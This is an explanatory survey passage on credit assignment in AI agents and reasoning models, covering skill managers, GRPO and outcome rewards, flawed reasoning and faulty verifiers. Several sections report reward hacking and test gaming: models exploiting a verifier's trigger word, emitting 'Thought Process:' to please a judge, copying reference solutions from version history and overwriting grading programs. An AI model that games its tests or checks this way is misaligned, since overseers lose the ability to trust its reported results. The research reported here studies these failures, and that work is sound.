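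Tracing a failure to a specific fault is possible in some settings. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) tested a tool that classifies failures caused by *skills*, which are stored instructions for particular kinds of task. The tool identified the exact type of fault in 111 of 125 cases, based on the majority verdict of three runs. It sometimes confused a skill that didn't suit the environment with one that put a file in the wrong place. This matters because the first needs a narrower scope, while the second needs a correction. The test was also easier than ordinary use, where a developer first has to find out whether the skill caused the failure.

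*AECG* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this uncertainty by requiring more evidence to count a failure against a skill than to credit a success. Its system manages skills for teams of agents. When a team succeeds, every skill it applied gets credit. When a team fails, two language models separately try to identify the skill responsible, and the failure counts against a skill only if both name the same one with enough confidence. Otherwise, the system keeps the failed run on file but leaves the skills' records unchanged.

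This protects sound skills, but it also makes bad ones look better. Suppose a team uses a skill in 100 runs and 50 fail. If the judges agree on the cause in only 10 of those failures, the record shows 50 successes and 10 failures, a success rate of 83%.

A sound strategy can also fail because the agent used it outside its scope. If the recursive search succeeds on 90% of shallow folders and 10% of deep ones, and the agent meets both equally often, its overall success rate is 50%. That is low enough for ReMe to delete it, even though it works well on shallow folders. An estimator like BEAM's could learn to give it a high mean for shallow folders and a low mean for deep ones.

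AECG can make the same distinction in the text of a skill. If a skill fails only in one context, the system narrows the conditions for using it, and if it fails across contexts, the system rewrites the procedure. It then replays earlier runs and adopts the new version only if it fixes the failures without breaking too many past successes. AECG also stops lessons that one agent learned in its own role from becoming advice for the whole team. Removing this restriction lowered accuracy by up to 16.9 percentage points.

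The third possibility is that the environment has changed. Luo and colleagues note that strategies can gradually stop working without any obvious sign, while still looking relevant to the task. The agent should then trust the strategy less, and the question is how quickly. A lesson with 97 successes in 100 trials would need 94 failures in a row before the mean of its Beta distribution fell to 0.5, which is much too slow if a website has been redesigned. In MemRL, a lesson with a score near 1 would fall below 0.5 after two failures, which is too quick if the agent was merely unlucky.

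Tian and colleagues keep two Beta distributions for each skill. The slow one weights all results equally, and the fast one gives older results less weight. If the fast mean drops well below the slow one, the skill has probably become less reliable. Suppose a skill succeeds 20 times and then fails three times, and each new result reduces the weight of older ones by a fifth in the fast distribution. The slow mean is then 0.84 and the fast mean 0.51. A skill that had always worked half the time would have similar means in both, so the gap distinguishes a recent decline from a long-standing weakness. The system reviews declining skills first if many later decisions depend on them.

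### Giving a demoted strategy another chance

An agent often can't tell which of these explanations is correct, so it makes sense to retry a demoted strategy occasionally. Thompson sampling does this automatically and tries the strategy less often as the evidence against it grows.

Suppose lesson A has failed in both of its trials, while lesson B has succeeded in 6 of 10. With a uniform prior, A's distribution is Beta(1, 3), with a mean of 0.25, and B's is Beta(7, 5), with a mean of 0.58. An agent that always picked the higher mean would use B until B's mean fell below A's. Thompson sampling, which draws a random value from each distribution and picks the lesson with the higher one, would pick A about 10% of the time. If A then succeeded, the chance of picking it next would rise to 23%, so a sound lesson that was unlucky at first can come back into use. If A had instead failed 20 times out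 of 20, it would be picked only about once in 10,000 draws.

Each new trial risks failing a real task, which is acceptable when searching through folders but not when making a payment. BEAM's version also depends on the estimator. If training leads the estimator to give a useful lesson a low value with too little uncertainty, the values sampled for that lesson will be too low for it to be selected.

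### A rule that only seemed to work

Some strategies should stop being trusted even though they appear to succeed. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson, 2026) studies a simulated warehouse robot that sometimes gets stuck. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, acts as a teacher and chooses whether the robot should, for example, plan a new route, wait, call a person or carry on. The program turns the teacher's answers into rules in a decision tree. Once the teacher has confirmed a rule in two separate runs, the program marks it as trusted, and the robot can then follow it without asking the teacher.

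One of the first rules was to wait whenever a moving pedestrian was on the route. An automatic judge counted a recovery as good if the robot advanced a metre within five seconds of the end of the wait. By that standard, the rule succeeded almost every time, because the pedestrian walked on and the robot started moving again. But most of these pedestrians would have moved out of the way even if the robot had not stopped.

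The researchers found this out with *counterfactual replay*. After each run, the program simulated the run again, replacing one recovery with an instruction to carry on. It labelled the recovery "needed" if the robot now failed or arrived clearly later, "unnecessary" if it arrived at about the same time, and "harmful" if it arrived clearly sooner or succeeded where it had originally failed. The program retired a rule after ten "unnecessary" or "harmful" labels, provided at most one in ten of the rule's labels was "needed".

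With replay, the waiting rule was gone by the sixth run in all three repetitions of the experiment, and it never received a "needed" label. Versions without replay kept the rule and waited about 500 times over 200 warehouse layouts, compared with 148 times for rules the researchers had written by hand. The extra waits used up the robot's time, and when a pedestrian had stopped for good, the robot kept waiting instead of calling a person.

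The table shows how many layouts each version handled correctly, either by reaching the goal or by calling a person when there was no way through.

| Version | 200 layouts during learning | 100 new layouts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 197 | 95 |
| Learned rules, no feedback | 192 | 92 |
| Learned rules, judge only | 194 | 92.7 |
| Learned rules, judge and replay | 198 | 94.7 |

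The gains from replay are small, partly because the other versions already handled most layouts. On the new layouts, one of the three trees that learned with replay did no better than those without feedback. Replay also required a simulator that could repeat a run almost exactly, with pedestrians following the same paths whatever the robot did. Real pedestrians react to robots, and the method has not yet been tested on a physical robot.

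Retiring a rule didn't always stop the teacher from proposing it again. In another experiment, the robot drove the same layout six times in a row. On three layouts where pedestrians crossed narrow gates, the program retired a waiting rule in eight of nine trials. But the teacher tended to give the same answer when it met the same situation, and in two trials it taught the robot the retired rule again on the next visit, even though the text it read included the rule's record.

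The developers could block a retired rule permanently, but that would also prevent some useful waits. In the replays on those layouts, 17 recoveries were labelled as needed and 179 as harmful. A narrower rule could keep the useful waits, but the robot would have to recognise when one was needed before it knew whether the pedestrian was going to move.

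## Training on outcomes: how flawed reasoning is rewarded

Training changes the model's weights, so nobody can simply retire a bad habit as the program retired the warehouse robot's waiting rule.

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The model attempts a task, a program such as an answer checker or a test suite determines whether the attempt succeeded, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies, explain that the reward takes little computation, needs no human labels, and was widely assumed to be hard to game.

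In its simplest form, an *outcome reward* is 1 if the verifier accepts the final result and 0 otherwise. A *process reward* also scores the intermediate steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that outcome rewards don't show which step caused a success or failure.

### One score for the whole run

Most open reasoning models learn through *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares each attempt with the others. If attempt i earns the reward rᵢ, its *advantage* is

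Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a coding agent tries four times to fix the same bug, and two attempts pass the tests. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

| Run | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Found the cause and fixed it | 1 | +1 |
| B | Blamed the wrong function, but its rewrite happened to remove the bug | 1 | +1 |
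| C | Found the cause, then mistyped a variable name in the fix | 0 | −1 |
| D | Guessed at a fix | 0 | −1 |

GRPO gives this number to every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in the run. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, with a cap on how much a single update can change. The false diagnosis in run B therefore gets the same boost as the correct one in run A, and the correct diagnosis in run C becomes less likely because of a typing mistake that came after it.

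Rare successes get a larger boost. If only one attempt in eight succeeds, the successful attempt's advantage is about +2.65. A lucky guess on a task the model nearly always fails can therefore affect training more than a sound solution to an easier task. If all attempts succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, no matter how many of the successes relied on unsound reasoning.

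### Unsound successes in training

*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models reach correct answers to maths problems through flawed reasoning. It counted a correct attempt as flawed if at least one step was logically invalid. Across three models, 20% to 40% of correct attempts were flawed. Another model, Qwen3-32B, judged the attempts. On labelled examples, about 85% of the attempts it flagged were flawed, and it caught about 91% of the flawed ones.

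The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ordinary outcome rewards. Its accuracy rose steadily, but throughout training about 30% of its correct answers came from flawed reasoning. When they instead treated those answers as failures, the model improved more slowly at first but ended with better scores on AIME, the competition maths benchmark.

They conclude that rewarding correct answers reached through flawed reasoning helps early in training and does harm later. A weak model rarely produces a fully sound solution, so it can learn more from a flawed route to the right answer than from failures alone. Once it can produce sound solutions, rewarding the flawed ones equally reinforces the old shortcuts.

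Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization (FAPO) gives a reward of 1 to a sound success, 0 to a flawed success and −1 to a failure. GRPO then compares these rewards within the group as usual. The table shows the resulting advantages for two invented groups of eight attempts.

| Group | Sound success | Flawed success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training: 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 failed | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
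| Late in training: 5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 failed | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

A flawed success has a positive advantage while failures outnumber sound successes, and a negative one once the reverse is true. Training therefore starts discouraging flawed successes without anyone having to decide when, and the change can come sooner on easy problems than on hard ones.

Qwen3-32B was too slow to judge every attempt during training, so Ding and colleagues trained a smaller model to find the first error in a solution. With this judge, training took less than 20% longer. The next table compares ordinary training with FAPO for Qwen2.5-32B.

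| Benchmark | Score, ordinary training | Score, FAPO | Flawed share of correct answers, ordinary training | Flawed share, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

FAPO made much less difference to the flawed share on GPQA-Diamond, where the questions are multiple choice and a model can guess the right letter. The flawed shares call for some caution because Qwen3-32B both measured them and supplied the labels for training the smaller judge, so the model may partly have learned to avoid what Qwen3-32B flags. In a small human check of 20 correct answers per benchmark, the number with flawed reasoning also fell, from 4 to 2 on AIME 2024, from 1 to 0 on AIME 2025 and from 10 to 7 on GPQA-Diamond.

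Other experiments favour checking the reasoning. In *PRIME* (2026), a reward that also required a consistent solution process raised one model's average accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7%, and a larger model's from 43.2% to 47.1%. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) reports that rewarding only outcomes made models worse at abductive reasoning (inferring an explanation from observations) than they were before this training. Giving 20% of the reward's weight to the reasoning steps reversed the decline.

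But models can exploit a reward for reasoning too. Ding and colleagues scored each attempt by the proportion of its steps that came before the first error. The model began writing only the steps it was confident about, and its progress stalled.

### Outcome rewards can also improve reasoning

Although GRPO sometimes rewards unsound reasoning, it may still favour sound reasoning on average. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a simple version of this. Let s be the chance that a sound attempt succeeds, u the chance that an unsound one does, p the share of attempts that are sound, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average advantages are

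sound attempts: (1 − p)(s − u) / σ

unsound attempts: −p(s − u) / σ

If s is greater than u, sound attempts have a positive average advantage and unsound ones a negative average.

In the earlier example, sound strategies succeed 90% of the time and unsound ones 50%. If half of the attempts are sound, each success gets +0.65 and each failure gets −1.53. Unsound attempts fail half the time, so they average −0.44, while sound attempts average +0.44. Training reinforces Run B's false diagnosis after its one lucky success, but should discourage it over many tasks if it usually leads to failure.

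Wen and colleagues acknowledge that sound reasoning may not always succeed more often. The averages also combine all kinds of unsound reasoning, but a particular shortcut has a positive average advantage whenever it succeeds more often than the group. The group in the example succeeds 70% of the time, so training would reinforce a flawed shortcut that works 80% of the time, even as unsound reasoning became rarer overall.

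To test their claim, the researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with RLVR. A common measure, pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. By this measure, the original model catches up with the trained one as K grows. But pass@K also counts lucky answers, so the researchers required the reasoning to be correct too, and had a smaller model check each solution several times. The trained model then stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 for every K up to 1,024. The gap was smaller on two easier maths benchmarks, and there was none on a third that included many physics problems.

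In their own training run, the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning also rose from the start. Ding and colleagues found almost no change in theirs. The two groups used different models and different judges, so it's hard to say which result is more typical. Even in the run where the share rose, a substantial fraction of the model's solutions still contained flawed reasoning after 180 steps, by which point it answered nearly all the easy training questions correctly.

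Researchers also dispute whether training teaches models to reason in ways they couldn't before. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that the original models can already find valid solutions given enough attempts. In one manual check, the original model had produced at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 questions it had answered, and the trained model had done so for 23 of its 25. Training could still make sound reasoning more frequent, which would help an agent that gets only one attempt.

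### Reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on

A model's reasoning can be free of errors and still have no influence on its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured this influence in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They cut a model's reasoning short at each token, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full reasoning. The average difference is the reasoning's *causal importance*. A score near zero means the model had effectively chosen its answer before it started to reason.

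They also measured *sufficiency*, which is whether a reader could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. They deleted the answer from the reasoning and asked another model to predict it, once with the original question and once without. If both predictions matched, they counted the reasoning as sufficient. This test is lenient, since reasoning can pass with some steps missing.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of task, including algebra, puzzles and operations on grids of numbers. Training improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

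On some tasks, the model didn't need to write any reasoning. Where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer directly scored within about five points of the one trained to reason. On the other tasks, the model trained to reason scored 18 points higher. Success on the first group of tasks is therefore poor evidence for the written reasoning.

Two changes to the training made the reasoning matter more. On eight tasks where it had hardly mattered, the researchers trained the model on 64 worked examples from a stronger model before RLVR. After RLVR, causal importance was about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the examples, and accuracy was also higher. Alternatively, they added one of the two measures to the reward, which made the reasoning more important and easier to follow without reducing accuracy.

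These were small models answering self-contained questions. An agent in an environment might depend more on its thoughts, since it has to keep track of what it has seen and decide what to do next, but an outcome reward doesn't depend on whether it does.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

Training also depends on the verifier. Let ρ⁺ be the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong result and ρ⁻ the chance that it rejects a correct one. If these errors occur at random, the average difference in reward between correct and wrong results is

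J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

A verifier that accepts 10% of wrong results and rejects 20% of correct ones has a J of 0.7. The model still learns to favor correct results, because they receive more reward on average, but the signal is weaker. If J is zero, the reward carries no information about correctness, and if J is negative, the model learns to give wrong answers.

Verifiers differ in the mistakes they make. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct maths answers but accepted no wrong ones, while a language model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. J, which is one minus the sum of these two error rates, was about 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the model. False positives also seem to do more harm than false negatives when J is the same.

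Models can sometimes tolerate many random errors in their rewards. When researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%. In another experiment, reversing the rewards of just 10% of individual attempts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Random errors therefore only partly average out, and the damage depends on the model and the training method.

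Verifier errors are more dangerous when the model can learn to trigger them. One experiment used a verifier that accepted wrong answers to arithmetic questions if the response contained a trigger word. With the trigger "python", the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. Inserting the word worked on every question, so the model could stop doing the arithmetic. With the opening word "Certainly" as the trigger, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

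This also happens with verifiers that nobody deliberately broke. In another study, a language model acting as a judge tended to accept responses that began like reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from verifier errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the model can find and reproduce them. Their evidence is strongest for maths and short programs. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and none studied verifier errors in training agents to act on an environment over long tasks.

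### Training on a leaky test suite

A weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so its errors don't average out the way a verifier's random errors would. A model earns the reward each time it writes that program.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested how much harm this does, and chose the main analysis before collecting the data. Zhang trained copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 250 short Python problems from MBPP. One set earned rewards based on the original tests, of which there were about three per problem, and the other on a larger collection of about 105 per problem. Everything else was the same.

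The leaky original tests greatly exaggerated the model's progress but did little measurable damage to its ability. The copies trained with them earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. On 292 new problems, which Zhang scored with the larger kind of test suite, they did only 0.20 points worse (90% confidence interval: 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse), well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

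Zhang also examined all 2,821 rewarded attempts that passed the original tests and failed the larger suite. About 48% were wrong programs. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faulty extra tests that rejected correct code. Two other small models produced similar patterns, with shares of 45% and 63%.

In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the extra tests, so all of the positive advantage in those groups went to suspect code. This makes the small effect on ability more surprising.

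This may be because the model had nothing new to exploit. It already made the same kinds of mistake before training, and the share of rewarded attempts that failed the extra tests didn't grow, even when Zhang doubled the length of training. The wrong programs also varied, and all 55 for the problem that produced the most were different. A trick like writing "python" can earn a reward on any question, but a program that passes the weak tests for one problem usually won't earn a reward on another.

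The result covers models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short programs and at most 800 training steps. Training a larger model for longer might expose a more general weakness. Developers can at least identify the riskiest problems before training, with little computation. Zhang sampled 16 solutions to each problem from the untrained model and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the larger suite. This closely predicted the problems on which training would later reward suspect code, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

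### Gaming the tests

An agent can also pass a test without doing the task, such as by finding a reference solution it wasn't supposed to see or by interfering with the program that grades it. This earns the full outcome reward. A trick that always passes succeeds more often than honest attempts that sometimes fail, so GRPO reinforces it.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 successful trajectories from several benchmarks. They counted a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly used a trick in a way that could affect its score. Language models made these judgments and matched the human verdict in all 31 cases where two human reviewers agreed.

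The largest changes were on SWEBench Pro, a set of software problems. Claude Opus 4.7 had violations on 24% of the tasks compared, Claude Fable 5 on 73%, and Fable 5.1 on 11%. Among OpenAI's models, the rate was 2% for GPT-5.1, 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. In many of the violations, the model found the reference solution in the project's version history.

Differences between the tasks don't fully explain the recent drop. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed in the later comparison, Fable 5 had violations on 67%. But access to the internet and to version histories varied between tests, so the figures describe the models' behavior in particular settings, not a fixed tendency to cheat.

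These were evaluations, so they don't show how the models learned the behaviour. Gupta and Joshi cite a training study in which models could overwrite the program that tested their code. Two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. Six other models first learned from example runs, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of them began to cheat within 100 training steps, and their real performance then collapsed.

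### Learning the wrong reason to use a tool

An agent can also learn a bad habit when the verifier judges answers correctly and nobody cheats. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions with two tools, a web search and a Python interpreter. Half of the 1,000 training questions asked for facts, which searching helps to find, and half were maths problems, which code helps to solve. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct.

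In each experiment, the researchers added irrelevant text to one kind of question. For example, every factual question might carry a tag that looked like an entry in a web index. The agent could then learn to search either because it needed a fact or because it saw the tag. Both reasons led to the same searches and the same rewards, so the outcomes couldn't show which one the agent had learned.

The researchers added the same text to maths problems to find out which reason the agent had learned. The table shows how often the agent searched with and without the text.

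| Added text | DeepMath problems, with and without | GSM8K (school maths), with and without |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | 22.6% and 2.7% | 40.1% and 0.9% |
| Instruction to mark the final answer | 23.4% and 1.7% | 9.5% and 0.0% |
| "Reference" tag | 9.5% and 1.8% | 21.3% and 1.2% |

The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points. In agents trained without the added text, including it in maths problems raised the search rate by less than two points.

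In the reverse experiment, the maths questions in training included text associated with programming, but this didn't make the agent use Python noticeably more on factual questions. The researchers point out that the agent had learned only one of the tasks well. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%.

The researchers swapped the texts in case the text about programming was simply a weaker cue. They added text associated with searching to the maths questions in training, but the agent still failed to learn those questions, and the text had no clear effect. When they added text associated with programming to the factual questions, it later raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. The habit seems to require both a tool the agent has learned to use well and a cue that fits the tool. But there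 were only two tools, and the agent learned only one, so something else about searching might explain the difference.

The association between text and tool also had to be strong. When the researchers varied how closely the instruction to mark the answer was tied to factual questions, the agent learned the habit at 80% or above but not at 70%. The threshold may differ for other cues or with longer training.

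An outcome reward does little to correct such a habit, because an agent that searches needlessly and ignores the results still earns the full reward if it answers correctly. Yang and colleagues therefore had a language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every call that wasn't. The effect of the added text then fell to 0.3 percentage points or less. With the web-index tag present, the agent scored 92.8% on GSM8K, compared with 83.0% without the penalty.

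The results for this penalty come from maths problems, where the agent didn't need to search. They don't show whether it still searched when it should or had just learned never to search on maths problems. The study also used only one seven-billion-parameter model and trained each version once, for 30 steps.

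## Tracing an outcome back to a thought

The agent that learned to search whenever it saw an irrelevant tag earned full credit for those searches because its answers were correct. An outcome reward doesn't show whether a thought produced an action, or whether the action produced the outcome. Researchers have studied both links, mostly by changing part of a run and observing the effect.

### Did the thought produce the action?

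When Kim and colleagues swapped an agent's thoughts partway through a task, the probabilities of its next action shifted to match the new thoughts. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* that an agent can also know something and act against it.

The agent, built on the model gpt-oss-20b, has to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. At each step it sees the whole grid and whether it has the key. It then writes some reasoning and moves left, right, up or down.

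The researchers estimated what the agent believed and what it preferred. For beliefs, they trained small classifiers, called *probes*, to work out the agent's position, and whether it had the key and had opened the door, from the model's internal activity. For preferences, they gave each state of the game a value, chosen so that the values predicted the agent's moves as well as possible. The *belief-action gap* is the value the agent gives up by making its actual move instead of the best move available given its beliefs:

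gap = max over a′ of E[ g(state after a′) ] − E[ g(state after a) ]

Here a is the agent's move, g is the value of a state, and E averages over the states the agent might believe it is in. If the gap is zero, the agent chose the best move given its beliefs and preferences.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the agent had to move immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first, so reasoning seems to have brought its moves closer to its beliefs. This wasn't because the agent represented the grid more clearly after reasoning. In states that weren't in their training data, the probes identified the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards.

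These measurements are indirect because the gap compares the agent's move with beliefs inferred from the model's activity, not with the thought it wrote. The estimated values also predicted moves poorly, matching only 29% before reasoning and 45% afterwards in unfamiliar states. The researchers fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so part of the fall may come from the change in values.

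They also asked the model direct questions about its surroundings. In three cases where the agent had walked into a wall, the model correctly answered that the direction was blocked. Three cases are only an illustration, and the question may have drawn out information the model hadn't used when it moved.

In another experiment, the researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through, so much of the text came after the choice was in effect settled.

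But the text could still change the decision. The researchers paired the grid from one decision with reasoning from another that had led to a different move. The model gave that move an average probability of 60% to 67%, depending on how much of the reasoning they used, and gave the move it had originally made on the grid 13% to 17%.

Adding a single sentence could change the model's move. When the researchers added a claim that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to it if it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 70%. When that probability was 95% or above, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time.

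### Inserting a wrong reason

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Agentic Critical Training* whether a model would follow a bad reason for an action. They first trained Qwen3-8B to choose between two actions in ALFWorld, one from an expert's run and one proposed by the untrained model. The reward depended on the model's choice and not on its reasoning.

The researchers then gave the original and trained models 400 new pairs of actions. Each model reasoned freely, chose without reasoning, or continued from a plausible but wrong argument that the researchers had inserted as if the model had written it.

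| Result | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choice with its own reasoning | 45.00% | 86.50% |
| Correct choice without reasoning | 46.25% | 80.75% |
| Correct choice after the wrong argument | 2.25% | 50.75% |
| Chose the action the wrong argument favoured | 81.75% | 28.25% |

The original model usually followed the inserted argument, but its own reasoning didn't make it more accurate. A thought can therefore strongly influence an action without improving an agent's chance of success.

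The trained model's reasoning did help, by about six percentage points. The model was also better at resisting the wrong argument, which is useful in an agent but causes a problem for the rule. It chose correctly after a wrong thought in about half of the cases, so rewarding those thoughts for the success would have reinforced arguments the model had overridden.

### Which facts the action depended on

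Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, asks a similar question about the information an agent is given. An action shows *causal state binding* if it changes when the decisive information changes and stays the same when only irrelevant details change.

In Jia's tests, a model chose from six responses, such as option A, option B or deferring the decision. One piece of information in the prompt determined the right response. Jia scored each model by how often it responded correctly when that information changed, minus how often it changed its response because of an irrelevant detail.

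Removing only the decisive information from the context reduced Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy from 99.8% to 3.7%. In a separate test, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3-Max responded correctly every time when given only the decisive information. But that information included a code for the right action, so the models had little to work out.

A related score was also useful on a more realistic task, where models had to find the files that needed changing to fix 300 software issues. To predict which attempts would succeed, Jia used features such as the model's confidence and how often its repeated answers agreed. With the score added, the predictor had a 93.5% chance of ranking a random success above a random failure, up from 87.3%.

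Jia makes no claim about whether the models' reasoning caused their actions. The method can still help a developer question an explanation. If an agent says it chose a flight because of the price, but still chooses it when the price changes a lot, the stated reason probably doesn't explain the choice.

### When the agent didn't act on its thought

Suppose an agent writes that the way left is blocked, goes left anyway and hits a wall. The collision confirms that the thought was true, but under a simple version of the rule, the thought would count as unreliable because the action failed.

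The failure counts against the agent's way of choosing actions. A program that compares each proposed move with the preceding thought might help, but better information about walls wouldn't, because the agent already had that information.

When an agent acts against its own stated thought and fails, the failure doesn't show what would have happened if it had followed the thought. Suppose the agent writes that the soap is probably in the kitchen, then searches the bathroom and finds none. That result isn't evidence against the soap being in the kitchen and, if anything, makes it a little more likely.

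An observation can test a thought's claim about the world even when the thought didn't cause the action. But the action's success or failure is evidence about the thought's advice only if the agent followed that advice.

A developer reading the trajectory can see when the thought recommends one action and the agent takes another. When the two agree, it is harder to tell whether the thought influenced the action, since the agent might have done the same without it. To find out, the developer has to compare runs with and without the thought.

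### How much difference a thought made

In *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, Zhang defines the credit for a step as the difference between two average rewards:

credit = E[ R | original step ] − E[ R | replacement step ]

R is the reward for the whole run. Both averages are over runs that start from the same state, and the agent and verifier work in the same way after the step. The inputs are a saved state, the original step and a rule for replacing or removing it. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the output ranges from −1 to 1.

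Suppose an agent has to find a lettuce. It writes that lettuce belongs in the fridge, opens the fridge and completes the task. A developer restores the state just before the thought and runs the rest of the task many times. The agent succeeds in 80% of runs with the original thought and 75% without it, so the thought's credit is

0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05

The agent would probably have succeeded without the thought, so the thought deserves little credit for the run's success. It was still a good reason for what the agent already tended to do.

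The action may have mattered much more than the thought. Suppose the agent succeeds 85% of the time if it opens the fridge next and 35% of the time if it does anything else. The thought raises the chance that it opens the fridge from 80% to 90%. The two success rates are then

with the thought: 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.80

without the thought: 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.75

Opening the fridge raises the chance of success by 0.5, but the thought raises the chance of opening the fridge by only 0.1, so the thought's credit is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If a method scores the thought and action together as one step, the thought can get credit that belongs to the action. Multiplying the two effects assumes that the thought affects only the next action, but a real agent may read it again later.

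Small differences are hard to measure. With 20 runs in each condition, the developer would expect about 16 successes with the thought and 15 without it, and chance could easily reverse that order. The developer would need about 560 runs in each condition for a difference of 0.05 in success rate to be twice its standard error. With one run in each, the thought would look decisive 20% of the time and harmful 15% of the time.

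### The choice of replacement

The credit for a step also depends on what replaces it. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied this with maths problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts. The model compared one of its failed attempts with a reference solution, identified the first wrong step and wrote a single replacement step, which the paper calls a *self-proposed intervention*.

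The model then continued from the corrected step without seeing the reference solution. The researchers compared these attempts with ones that kept the wrong step and ones that resumed just before it.

| Starting point | Success rate | Problems solved at least once, out of 334 |
|---|---|---|
| After the original wrong step | 0.0713% | 29 |
| Just before the wrong step | 0.0726% | 31 |
| After a correction written with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 |
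| After a correction written without it | 0.171% | 47 |

Removing the incorrect step made almost no difference, perhaps because the model tended to make the same mistake again. Judging the step by the effect of removing it would therefore assign it almost no blame, much less than judging it by the effect of correcting it.

The two lowest success rates are inconsistent with the reported 32 attempts per problem, because solving 29 of the 334 problems even once would require a success rate of at least 0.27%. The correction would still have a large advantage at that rate.

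A successful correction doesn't prove that the original step was the only obstacle. The researchers discarded corrections that contained the final answer, but a correction could still include a useful idea from the reference solution. Corrections written without access to the solution were much less effective.

The researchers also trained the model on the corrections that led to at least one success. They first trained it to write the correct beginning of the attempt followed by the correction, then trained it further with ordinary outcome rewards. This improved accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of Olympiad-level problems, by nearly 14% over the original model.

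Removing one step at a time can miss the contribution of steps that duplicate each other, as in the tests of lessons. C3 and CCPO, two methods in Zhang's survey, use this leave-one-out comparison for the turns in an agent's run.

A *Shapley value* avoids the problem by averaging a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. If either of two steps is enough for success, and the agent always fails when both are missing, each gets a credit of 0.5. An exact calculation needs results for every combination of steps, and 20 steps have over a million combinations. SCAR, another method in the survey, therefore estimates the values from a sample.

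### Judging steps in hindsight

Some methods avoid reruns by estimating credit from the finished trajectory. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduce HCAPO, which estimates how likely the agent would have been to take each action if it had known how the run would end. The *hindsight ratio* for the action at step t is

ρₜ = h(aₜ | sₜ, outcome) / π(aₜ | sₜ)

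Here π is the probability the agent gave the action at the time, and h is the action's probability once the outcome is known. By Bayes' rule, the ideal ratio h/π in a successful run equals the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. An action that raises the chance of success from 40% to 80% has a ratio of 2.

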